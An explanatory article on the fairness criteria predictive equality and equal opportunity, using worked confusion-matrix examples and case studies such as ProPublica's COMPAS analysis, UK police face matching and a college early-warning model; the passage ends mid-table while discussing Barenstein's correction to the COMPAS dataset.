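# Predictive Equality and Equal Opportunity: Equal False Positive Rates, Equal False Negative Rates and the Harms Each Guards Against

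## The two errors of a yes-or-no prediction and how they are measured

Predictive equality and equal opportunity are two standards of fairness for yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a loan applicant will repay. Any prediction method will sometimes raise a false alarm (a yes when the truth is no) and sometimes miss a real case (a no when the truth is yes). Predictive equality requires false alarms to be equally common in every group of people, for instance among Black and white defendants, while equal opportunity requires the same of misses. How common an error is depends on the total it is measured against, and much of the trouble in this subject comes from using the wrong total.

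*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) traces concern about unfair predictions to the 1960s, when specialists in educational testing began to study whether tests fairly predict success at school or work. Predictions now inform decisions about loans, jobs, pretrial detention, welfare and child protection. The current wave of research grew rapidly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, of bias against Black defendants.

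### From a score to a decision

A binary classifier is any rule that takes the available facts about a person and returns one of two labels, positive or negative. As in a medical test, "positive" means that the condition being tested for is present, even if that condition is undesirable. In the example below, the condition is reoffending.

Most classifiers first give each person a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of the outcome. Somebody then picks a threshold, the score at which the decision changes from no to yes. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* illustrates this with a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

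In an invented group of 150 defendants, a model gives each person one of four scores. The court releases them all, so everyone's outcome is on record, and 50 of them reoffend.

| Score | Defendants | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.4, so everyone at or above it is predicted to reoffend. Comparing these predictions with the outcomes gives a table with four cells, called a confusion matrix.

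| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend | 32 true positives | 28 false positives | 60 |
| Predicted not to reoffend | 18 false negatives | 72 true negatives | 90 |
| Total | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The 28 false positives are people labeled high-risk who do not reoffend, and the 18 false negatives are people labeled low-risk who do.

### The rates and their denominators

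Raw counts are unsuitable for comparing a large group with a small one, so the literature uses shares. The important column in the next table is the second, which shows who is counted in each denominator.

| Measure | Among whom | Share who | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | everyone | reoffended | 50/150 = 33% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | people who reoffended | had a positive prediction | 32/50 = 64% |
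| False negative rate (FNR) | people who reoffended | had a negative prediction | 18/50 = 36% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | people who did not reoffend | had a positive prediction | 28/100 = 28% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | people with a positive prediction | reoffended | 32/60 = 53% |

In symbols, let Y be the true outcome and Ŷ the prediction, each equal to 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and read the vertical bar as "given that". Then:

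- FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)
- FNR = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1)
- TPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) = 1 − FNR
- PPV = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1)

The TPR and the FNR are shares of the same 50 people and add up to 1, so two groups with equal true positive rates must also have equal false negative rates. Unlike the TPR, the PPV is calculated among the people predicted positive, as the share whose outcome is actually positive.

The FPR and the PPV both depend on the same 28 false positives. These are 28% of the 100 people who did not reoffend, which is the false positive rate, and 47% of the 60 people with a positive prediction, which is 1 minus the PPV. Either number could be described as "how often the classifier raises a false alarm", and even careful writers confuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of everyone predicted to have the trait. On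 the invented table, that definition gives 47% instead of the correct 28%.

The distinction matters because the two shares can rank groups in opposite orders. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives a made-up lending example with an orange and a blue group, in which "positive" means that the model predicts repayment. Twenty people in each group would default. The model wrongly predicts that 8 of the orange defaulters and 4 of the blue ones will repay, so the false positive rates are 40% and 20%. (The paper's text swaps these two rates, but its counts are clear.) The model predicts repayment for 36 orange applicants and 12 blue ones in total, so 22% of its positive predictions are wrong for the orange group and 33% for the blue group. Positive predictions are therefore more reliable for the orange group, even though its false positive rate is higher.

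Which denominator to use depends on whose question the rate is meant to answer. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that in hiring, a qualified applicant may care most about the true positive rate, the chance that someone qualified gets the job, while the firm may care most about the PPV, the chance that someone it hires is qualified. Mitchell and colleagues generalise this to say that rates calculated among people with the same true outcome fit the viewpoint of the people being evaluated, and rates calculated among people with the same prediction fit the viewpoint of the decision-maker. They also report an argument for the decision-maker's viewpoint, that nobody knows the outcome when the decision is made, so it makes sense to group people by the prediction.

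Two fairness standards follow from that second viewpoint. A score is calibrated if, at each value of the score, the outcome is equally frequent in every group. Defendants with a score of 0.6, for example, would reoffend equally often whichever group they belong to. Some authors also require the frequency to match the score, as it does in the invented table, where 12 of the 20 people with a score of 0.6 reoffend.

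Predictive parity requires the PPV to be equal across groups, so that a positive prediction is right equally often in each. A calibrated score does not guarantee this when a threshold turns it into yes-or-no labels, because people above the threshold may score just over it in one group and far over it in another.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold in the invented example from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the prediction for the 30 defendants with a score of 0.4 from positive to negative. Eighteen of them did not reoffend, so there are 18 fewer false positives, and the false positive rate falls from 28% to 10%. The other 12 did reoffend, so they become false negatives, and the false negative rate rises from 36% to 60%.

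| Threshold | FPR | FNR | TPR | PPV | Mistakes out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 33% | 100 |
| 0.4 | 28% | 36% | 64% | 53% | 46 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 60% | 40% | 67% | 40 |
| 0.8 | 2% | 84% | 16% | 80% | 44 |

With a fixed score, raising the threshold can only change positive predictions to negative ones. This can remove false positives and add false negatives, but it can never add a false positive or remove a false negative.

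The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the trade-off between the two errors by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. For the invented group, it starts at zero on both axes, where nobody gets a positive prediction, passes through 2% false positives with 16% true positives, 10% with 40%, and 28% with 64%, and ends at 100% on both. Random guessing produces a straight diagonal, because labeling a random third of everyone positive catches a third of the reoffenders and wrongly flags a third of everybody else. A perfect classifier would reach the top left corner, where the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero. Changing the threshold only moves the classifier along its curve, so reducing both error rates at once generally requires a better score, which raises the curve.

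The best place on the curve for the threshold depends on how bad each error is. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that if the score is the true probability and both errors are equally bad, a threshold of one half minimises mistakes. In the invented group, this threshold gives a positive prediction to people with scores of 0.6 and 0.8 and produces 40 mistakes, the fewest possible. If a false positive is twice as bad as a false negative, the break-even point rises to two thirds, and only the ten people with a score of 0.8 get a positive prediction. Choosing a threshold always involves some judgement about which error is worse, even if that judgement is unstated.

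The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the face-matching software behind the UK's Police National Database. Testers searched for 401 people among about 180,000 reference images, which included another picture of the person in some searches but not in others. The software returns a possible match when the similarity between two faces passes a threshold, set on the software's own scale rather than as a probability. At a threshold of 0.90, it found the right person in 91.9% of the searches where the person was in the database, and it returned no false matches. At 0.80, it found the right person in 99.0% of those searches, with a false match rate of 2.7%. At 0.70, the figures were 99.8% and 32.6%, far too large an increase in false matches for a gain of less than one percentage point in correct ones.

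In 2024, after a warning that the facial recognition system was biased, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for a match. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) cites documents showing that the council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained about losing leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. These figures include both correct and incorrect matches, so they do not show how many real suspects the police missed.

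### Why compare error rates between groups

One obvious way to check whether a classifier treats two groups alike is to compare its accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, for each group. Mitchell and colleagues tie this standard to cases where false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. Where one error is more harmful, two groups can have equal accuracy and still be treated differently, because one may get mostly false positives and the other mostly false negatives.

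With the threshold at 0.4, the classifier makes 46 mistakes in the invented group, so its accuracy is 104 out of 150, or 69%. In a second invented group of 150, also with 50 reoffenders, it produces 18 false positives and 28 false negatives, which gives the same number of mistakes and the same accuracy. But the false positive rate is 28% in the first group and 18% in the second, while the false negative rates are 36% and 56%. The classifier therefore labels law-abiding members of the first group high-risk about one and a half times as often as law-abiding members of the second, a difference that the accuracy figures don't show. ProPublica made the same kind of complaint about COMPAS. Its journalists wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that the score was wrong about equally often for Black and for white people, "but in very different ways".

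Checking just one of the two error rates can mislead as well. The National Physical Laboratory broke its results down by the ethnicity of the person in the search photograph:

| | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate at threshold 0.9 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% |
| False positive rate at threshold 0.9 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| True positive rate at threshold 0.8 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
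| False positive rate at threshold 0.8 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |

An auditor who looked only at false positives at 0.9 would find the groups equal and miss an eleven-point gap in how often the software finds the right person. Looking only at true positives at 0.8 would miss a large gap in false matches, because the true positive rates are almost equal there. The white false positive rate is so small that its standard error is as large as the rate itself, which makes the exact ratio between the groups unreliable, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. The gap in false matches also matters to people who never appear in a search photograph, because a false match points to somebody in the database, who could become a suspect. Most of the people the software returns belong to the same demographic group as the person in the photograph.

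## The two criteria, and why their meaning depends on which outcome is called positive

Predictive equality and equal opportunity together make up a stricter criterion called equalized odds. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It allows a prediction to depend on a person's group only through the person's true outcome. In lending, the chance of a positive prediction must be the same in every group among people who repay their loans, and also among people who default.

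Write G for a person's group, and keep Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the prediction. For any two groups a and b:

- Predictive equality: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)
- Equalized odds: both equations hold.

The first equation compares false positive rates. The second compares true positive rates, which comes to the same thing as comparing false negative rates.

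Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity as a relaxation of equalized odds. They observed that in many yes-or-no problems, Y = 1 is the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or receiving a promotion. A lender might then only have to give everyone who would repay the same chance of a loan, with no requirement about those who would default. This weaker requirement typically costs the lender less, as their study of credit scores illustrates.

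The name predictive equality comes from work on pretrial detention. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) set Y = 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released, and treat detention as the positive decision. Predictive equality requires that, among defendants who would not commit such a crime, courts detain the same share in each racial group. The paper describes this as equal accuracy, measured by the false positive rate, which explains the name. The description is loose, because a court could meet the condition and still release dangerous defendants far more often in one group than in another. The definition also applies to the detention decision rather than the risk score, so if judges often overrule the score, equal error rates in the score do not guarantee equal error rates in detention.

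Hardt, Price and Srebro therefore use "1" for the good outcome, while Corbett-Davies and colleagues use it for the bad one. Both criteria, as first used, still protect the same kind of person, someone whose true outcome calls for the better decision.

### What each criterion leaves free

Each criterion equalizes one error rate across groups and puts no limit on the other. *Machine learning fairness notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020), a survey of fairness definitions, gives an extreme hiring example. Two qualified women and two qualified men apply, and the model picks one of each, so equal opportunity holds with a true positive rate of 50% for both sexes. The model also picks 94 of the 95 unqualified men and rejects the only unqualified woman. Hiring another thousand unqualified men would not affect equal opportunity, because the true positive rate is calculated only among qualified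 applicants.

Predictive equality likewise allows false negative rates to differ. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, imagine police deciding which of six pedestrians to stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. One of their classifiers stops both armed men but only one of the two armed women, so the false negative rate is 0% for men and 50% for women. It also stops the one unarmed man and the one unarmed woman, so predictive equality holds because the false positive rate is 100% for both sexes.

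A criterion of this kind requires error rates to be equal across groups but doesn't limit how high they are. Hardt, Price and Srebro note that a predictor that gives everybody the same answer satisfies even equalized odds. For example, a lender who approves nobody treats all repayers alike and all defaulters alike. A perfect predictor also satisfies equalized odds.

### The same decisions with the labels reversed

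Suppose that a lender decides on 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and that everyone's true outcome is somehow known.

| | Would repay | Of these, approved | Would default | Of these, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 720 | 200 | 60 |
| Group B | 600 | 540 | 400 | 60 |

Here "positive" means "predicted to repay", and the lender approves everyone with a positive prediction. The lender rejects 80 of the 800 repayers in group A and 60 of the 600 in group B, so the false negative rate is 10% in both. It approves 60 of the 200 defaulters in group A and 60 of the 400 in group B, so the false positive rates are 30% and 15%. Equal opportunity therefore holds, but predictive equality fails because group A's false positive rate is twice group B's.

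A second analyst checks the same decisions but treats the model as a detector of bad loans, so "positive" means "predicted to default". A false positive is now a repayer whom the lender rejects, and a false negative is a defaulter whom the lender approves.

| | Group A | Group B | Name if "will repay" is positive | Name if "will default" is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers rejected | 80/800 = 10% | 60/600 = 10% | False negative rate | False positive rate |
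| Defaulters approved | 60/200 = 30% | 60/400 = 15% | False positive rate | False negative rate |

The second analyst reports that predictive equality holds and equal opportunity fails. Both analysts are right, and every applicant receives the same decision in both analyses. Reversing the labels replaces Y with 1 − Y and Ŷ with 1 − Ŷ, so the false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), becomes P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1), which is the old false negative rate. Equalized odds is unaffected because it requires both error rates to be equal across groups, and reversing the labels only swaps the two requirements. In the example, equalized odds fails under either labeling.

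It is easy to mistake which outcome a paper calls positive. Hardt, Price and Srebro first give "default on loan" as an example of the outcome to be predicted, and soon afterwards give "not defaulting on a loan" as an example of Y = 1. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) explains the criteria with an insurer that screens claims for fraud, where "positive" means fraudulent. Equal opportunity then means that the insurer catches fraudulent men and fraudulent women at the same rate, which is not a benefit to either group. Predictive equality is the criterion that protects people with honest claims.

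### Does a positive prediction bring a benefit or a burden?

Whom a criterion protects therefore depends on what happens to a person who gets a positive prediction, not on the criterion's name. An error against a person gives them the worse decision when their true outcome called for the better one. An error in a person's favour is the reverse.

| A positive prediction brings | The false positive rate counts | The false negative rate counts |
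|---|---|---|
| A burden (detention, dismissal, a fraud investigation) | **Errors against the person**, such as detaining a defendant who would not have reoffended | **Errors in the person's favour**, such as releasing a defendant who then reoffends |
| A benefit (a loan, a job, a place on a support programme) | **Errors in the person's favour**, such as lending to someone who then defaults | **Errors against the person**, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid |

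In the first row, predictive equality equalizes the errors against the person, and in the second row, equal opportunity does. Hardt (2017) states in *CS 294*, the slides for a course on fairness in machine learning, that equal opportunity suits cases where the positive outcome is desirable, so that false negatives do the main harm. Makhlouf and colleagues make the same distinction using hiring, where a false negative means rejecting a good candidate, and firing, where a false positive means dismissing a good employee.

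In the lending example, the lender makes errors against applicants equally often in both groups, and errors in their favour twice as often in group A. This description is the same whichever outcome is called positive.

Guides to auditing use a version of the same rule. *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for checking predictions for bias, recommends comparing false positives when an intervention is "punitive" and false negatives when it is "assistive". *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) gives denying bail as an example of a punitive intervention and allocating benefits as an example of an assistive one. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) applies the rule to language models used for classification.

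The rule determines which type of error to compare, but not which denominator to use. For punitive interventions, *Aequitas* lists both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate, which is the share of positive predictions that are wrong (1 minus the PPV). For assistive ones, it lists the false negative rate and the false omission rate, which is the share of negative predictions that are wrong. The choice can affect whether a model passes. In the toolkit's worked example, the model passes on false positive rates by sex, but the false discovery rate for women is 1.34 times the rate for men. To arrive at predictive equality, one therefore needs to know that a prediction brings a burden and also have a reason to count errors among people with the same true outcome.

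### One prediction, two uses

The row of the table that applies can change even when the label stays the same. In most of the debate about recidivism scores, a high-risk label means a harsher decision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analyses that use but notes that US federal courts have a score, the PCRA, meant to guide efforts to reduce risk. A high-risk label from the PCRA may be a benefit.

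Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, describe a project of this kind with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office. Their model predicted who, among people with more than one earlier contact with the justice system, would have a new jail booking or misdemeanor case within six months. Staff would prepare an individual plan for each of the 150 people at highest risk, such as diversion to social services instead of a traditional sentence. They would use the plan only if the person returned with a new case.

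"Positive" here means much the same as it does for COMPAS, that the person will be in trouble with the law again. But a false positive does the person little harm, because it only wastes staff time on a plan that goes unused. A false negative is worse for the person, who returns when no plan has been prepared. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore compared true positive rates between ethnic groups, the rates that equal opportunity requires to be equal. An auditor who focused on false positives, as ProPublica did, would have missed the more harmful error.

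All of this assumes that the extra attention helps, which Rodolfa and colleagues say a working programme should keep testing. They also acknowledge that the wrong agency could misuse the system. If prosecutors used the same list to seek longer sentences, its false positives would become the errors that harm the person.

The project also shows that true positive rates and false negative rates can give different impressions of the same result. With only 150 places, the programme could reach very few of the people who would return. The true positive rate was 0.81% in the best-served group and 0.66% among white people, so the false negative rates were 99.19% and 99.34%. Compared as ratios, the true positive rate is about 23% higher in the best-served group, while the false negative rates are almost identical. When groups are only nearly equal, the verdict can therefore depend on which rate the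 auditor reports and whether the comparison uses ratios or differences.

Some decisions do not fit neatly into either row. Colleges use early warning systems to predict which students will fail to finish, so that advisers can contact them. A call from an adviser may help a struggling student, but a student who is doing well can take it as a judgement that they do not belong. A missed call and an unneeded call can therefore both harm the student, and protecting students from only one of these errors would need a separate argument about which is worse.

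### Nearly equal on one rate, far apart on the other

Such a system also shows how large the neglected gap can be with realistic data. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to train a model that predicts at enrolment who will complete their programme in the allowed time, and tested it on 42,138 held-back records. The paper uses "positive" to mean "predicted to succeed", and warns readers used to the opposite convention to swap the terms. A false positive is therefore a struggling student who never appears on an adviser's list, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up one of the scarce places on it.

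| Age group | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 93.8% | 43.0% |
| Over 35 | 96.6% | 66.8% |

The two age groups are within three percentage points of each other on equal opportunity but almost 24 points apart on predictive equality. The model misses two thirds of the older students who will not finish, compared with well under half of the younger ones. A college that published only the first column could call its system close to fair, even though the system misses the students it was bought to help at very different rates in the two groups.

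The near-equality in the first column is less impressive than it looks, because the model predicts success for 79% of the younger students and 91% of the older ones. When positive predictions are that common, true positive rates tend to be close to 100% and can't differ much.

McConvey and colleagues tried six methods for reducing such disparities, one of which aimed for equalized odds between women and men, subject to a minimum level of accuracy.

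| | True positive rate, before | True positive rate, after | False positive rate, before | False positive rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 96.6% | 99.8% | 56.1% | 83.7% |
| Men | 93.1% | 99.5% | 40.6% | 73.4% |

The gap in true positive rates fell from 3.5 points to 0.3, so equal opportunity very nearly holds. The gap in false positive rates also narrowed, from about 15 points to 10. Although the usual measures of group fairness all improved, the adjusted system missed more struggling students because it predicted success for nearly everybody. The share it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.

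These figures come from a replica that McConvey and colleagues built because they could not experiment on the college's own system. They present the exact rates to give a sense of scale, not to estimate the rates of any commercial product, and the logic does not depend on them.

### Other names for the same criteria

The literature has several names for each criterion, and most of them are harmless synonyms.

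| What must be equal across groups | Names |
|---|---|
| False positive rates | Predictive equality, false positive parity, false positive error rate balance |
| False negative rates (and so true positive rates) | Equal opportunity, true positive parity, false negative error rate balance |
| Both | Equalized odds, error rate balance, separation |

"Error rate balance" is Chouldechova's term for a property of a score at one threshold. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) splits it into two criteria, listed under the longer names in the table, and treats each as a relaxed version of separation. Separation means that the prediction is independent of the group once the true outcome is known. It can also apply to a whole score before anyone has chosen a threshold, which is a much stronger requirement. Hardt, Price and Srebro point out that if a score satisfies separation, so do the yes-or-no labels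 at every threshold. Balance at one threshold does not guarantee balance at others, as the test of the police face-matching software showed.

Zafar and colleagues use "disparate mistreatment" for any difference between groups in misclassification rates. They list five such rates: the overall error rate, the false positive and false negative rates, and the false discovery and false omission rates. They suggest equal false positive rates for pretrial risk assessment and equal false negative rates for loans. The term therefore covers both criteria discussed here and three others, so a claim that a classifier avoids disparate mistreatment is incomplete without the rate it refers to.

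"Predictive equality" is also easy to confuse with predictive parity, which requires equal PPVs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say in a footnote that calibration is sometimes called predictive parity too. Defrance and De Bie (2023) use "predictive equality" to mean equal false omission rates, and call equal false positive rates "false positive parity". In the lending example, with "will repay" as positive, the false omission rate is the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid. It is 36% in group A (80 of 220) and 15% in group B (60 of 400), whereas the false positive rates are 30% and 15%.

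Some writers on recidivism use "equality of opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates among people who do not reoffend. If "positive" means "predicted to reoffend", this does not match the formula that Hardt, Price and Srebro gave, but it agrees with their intention, because not reoffending is the advantaged outcome.

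## Recidivism prediction: who is harmed by each error

When a tool predicts that a defendant will reoffend, the prediction usually counts against them, so a false positive harms the defendant. A judge who relies on a false positive may jail someone who would not have reoffended. A person jailed for a few weeks can lose their job, and the harm extends to their family. Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, stresses the burden on children whose parent is in jail or prison.

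A false negative harms the victim of the crime that the prediction missed. The court releases a defendant who then robs or assaults someone who had no part in the decision. The defendant benefits at first but may later go to prison for the new crime. ProPublica's 2016 story on COMPAS contrasted Brisha Borden, a Black teenager with a high-risk score, with Vernon Prater, an older white man with a low-risk score. Two years after they were scored, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

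False negatives are easier to see than false positives. When a released defendant commits a crime, there is a victim and usually a police report. When a court detains someone who would have done nothing wrong, nobody can identify the mistake, because nobody knows how that person would have behaved if released. The judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed, which *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) calls the selective labels problem. An official who worries about blame therefore has a reason to prefer false positives.

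Predictive equality therefore protects defendants who would not reoffend. Equal opportunity requires a tool to miss the same share of reoffenders in every group. It is much less clear whom this protects, but the COMPAS figures help answer this.

### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how journalists obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, calculated the scores partly from a questionnaire that most defendants answered when they arrived in jail. The journalists limited the data to the 11,757 people scored before trial and searched court and jail records for new offences up to April 2016.

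A defendant counted as a reoffender if they were arrested again within two years of being scored. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. The error tables cover the 7,214 people who remained after the journalists removed those with less than two years of information.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labeled 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted every score of 5 or above as higher risk because Northpointe wrote in its guide for practitioners that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

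| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, labeled low-risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, labeled higher-risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, labeled low-risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, labeled higher-risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 44.85% | 349/1,488 = 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 27.99% | 461/966 = 47.72% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have the higher-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were 1.7 times as likely to have the low-risk label. COMPAS therefore failed both predictive equality and equal opportunity, and both gaps meant harsher labels for Black defendants. (Huq's summary of the study gets the second gap the wrong way round.)

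The choice of threshold affects how large the gap in false positive rates looks. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, and the difference between them shrank from 21 percentage points to 11. This stricter threshold would have spared most of the people wrongly labeled high risk in both groups, but it would have increased the relative disadvantage of Black defendants, as the ratio between the rates rose from about two to about three.

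COMPAS also scored defendants on their risk of violent reoffending. Of the 1,986 people labeled higher risk for violence, only 389 had a new arrest for a violent crime, so about four labels were wrong for every one that was right. The racial gaps had the same pattern as before. The false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, while the false negative rate was 38% for Black defendants and 63% for white defendants.

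ProPublica took its method from a 2006 study of a different tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. In that study, Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army examined 532 men in a work-release programme and found that the tool wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high-risk, compared with 27.7% of white men and 25% of Hispanic men. Such gaps were therefore not unique to COMPAS or Broward County. The defendants in ProPublica's tables were arrested more than a decade ago, and Whiteacre's data are older still, so neither set of figures shows how any tool performs today.

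### Who gains when misses are equal?

The gap in false negative rates most directly affects reoffenders. COMPAS gave a low-risk label to 48% of white reoffenders but only 28% of Black reoffenders. A Black reoffender could object to this unequal leniency, much as a speeding driver could object if police stopped only speeders of that driver's race. But this complaint is weaker than that of a defendant who was labeled higher-risk and did not reoffend, because neither group of reoffenders had a good claim to the low-risk label.

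Victims have a stronger claim, and Huq offers a reason to think they often belong to the offender's own community. Much violent crime in the United States occurs within racial groups, so preventing crimes by Black or white defendants mostly benefits people of the same race. If so, a high false negative rate among white defendants mainly endangers other white people.

The same fact complicates the case for reducing false positives among Black defendants. Raising the threshold for them is one way to do that, but it would also miss more Black reoffenders. Much of the resulting harm would fall on Black victims rather than on a mostly white public.

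Still, equal false negative rates would not protect communities equally. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, but a community's danger depends on how many it misses in total. COMPAS missed 532 reoffenders among 3,696 Black defendants, or 14 per 100 defendants, and 461 among 2,454 white defendants, or 19 per 100. If the false negative rate for white defendants had been 28%, the same as for Black defendants, COMPAS would have missed about 270 white reoffenders, or 11 per 100 white defendants. Equal opportunity would then hold, but COMPAS would miss more reoffenders per 100 Black defendants than per 100 white defendants.

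Even these figures are only a rough guide to danger, because a neighbourhood's exposure also depends on how many of its residents come before the courts and on which crimes the missed reoffenders commit. Huq's point concerns violent crime, while the general COMPAS score also covers misdemeanors.

Huq proposes asking whether a policy does a racial minority more harm than good overall, rather than equalizing either error rate. One of his reasons is that much of the harm of detention occurs whether or not the prediction was correct. The false positive rate leaves out the harm done by correct predictions. A child whose parent is in jail suffers even if the parent would have reoffended, and jailing many Black defendants contributes to public beliefs about Black criminality in either case.

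The difficulty with Huq's proposal is that it adds up harms and benefits that fall on different people. A court may jail one Black man needlessly and protect a Black woman by jailing another defendant, but her safety does not compensate the first man for his time in jail. Predictive equality concerns people like him, who would not reoffend. Huq concedes in a footnote that a larger proportion of false positives shifts the burden of crime control onto such members of the minority. He accepts that this may matter morally but doubts that it measures racial equity.

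Researchers also disagree about whether reducing false positives must harm the public. If the risk score stays the same, raising the threshold for labeling someone high-risk can only add to the false negatives recorded in the data. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) question whether these recorded false negatives are the ones that matter. They applied common fairness constraints to models built on the COMPAS data and argue that fairer predictions need not be worse at identifying people who will commit violent crimes. A model may look less accurate only because it no longer reproduces racial disparities in rearrest data.

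This argument weakens the claim that fairness must reduce public safety, but it does not prove that fairness leaves public safety unchanged. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. This gap makes it hard to show that a fairness-constrained model identifies fewer real offenders than the original, and just as hard to show that it identifies as many.

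### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe, now called equivant, rejected the charge of racial bias. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company argues that the journalists chose statistics that ignored the two groups' different base rates, and that COMPAS was equally accurate for both groups.

The best version of this reply is that a judge sees the score but not the outcome, and so cannot tell which defendants labeled higher-risk are false positives. The judge can reasonably ask how often the label is wrong. In ProPublica's own table, 805 of the 2,174 Black defendants labeled higher-risk did not reoffend (37%), compared with 349 of the 854 white defendants given that label (41%). The label was therefore slightly more reliable for Black defendants, and a judge had no reason to trust it less for them.

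Huq makes a similar point about officials in general, but he does not side with Northpointe, because he also rejects the company's preferred measure.

A score can be about equally reliable for both groups and still have such different false positive rates because the groups have different base rates of reoffending. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If a score tracks risk, a larger share of the group with the higher base rate will be above the threshold, and some of those extra people will not reoffend. The gap in false positive rates can therefore arise without any prejudice in the score.

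Later work on the same data gives Northpointe some support. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) detects no association between race and reoffending among defendants at the same COMPAS risk level over short follow-up periods. It suggests that housing, employment and social support may matter over longer periods, particularly for low-risk defendants.

The reliability of the low-risk label differed more between the groups. Among defendants labeled low-risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended. This difference hardly supports the claim that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because the label, if anything, understated their chance of rearrest.

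Northpointe has a good defence against the accusation that the label meant something different for each race, but it does not answer the complaint of a Black defendant who stays out of trouble. The 805 false positives are 37% of the Black defendants labelled higher risk, a share close enough to the one for white defendants that a judge could trust the label about equally for both races. They are also 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% for white defendants. As ProPublica found, people who would not reoffend were far more likely to be labelled higher risk if they were Black.

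### The error in ProPublica's dataset

Both sides used a flawed dataset. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that it included people scored after 1 April 2014, whom the journalists could not have followed for two years. ProPublica had kept anyone who had two years of information available or had reoffended within two years. Among defendants scored after that date, the rule kept only those who had reoffended.

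Barenstein found 998 such people, all of whom reoffended. Removing them leaves 6,216 defendants and lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
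| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Labeled higher-risk but did not reoffend | 37% | 45% | 41% | 51% |

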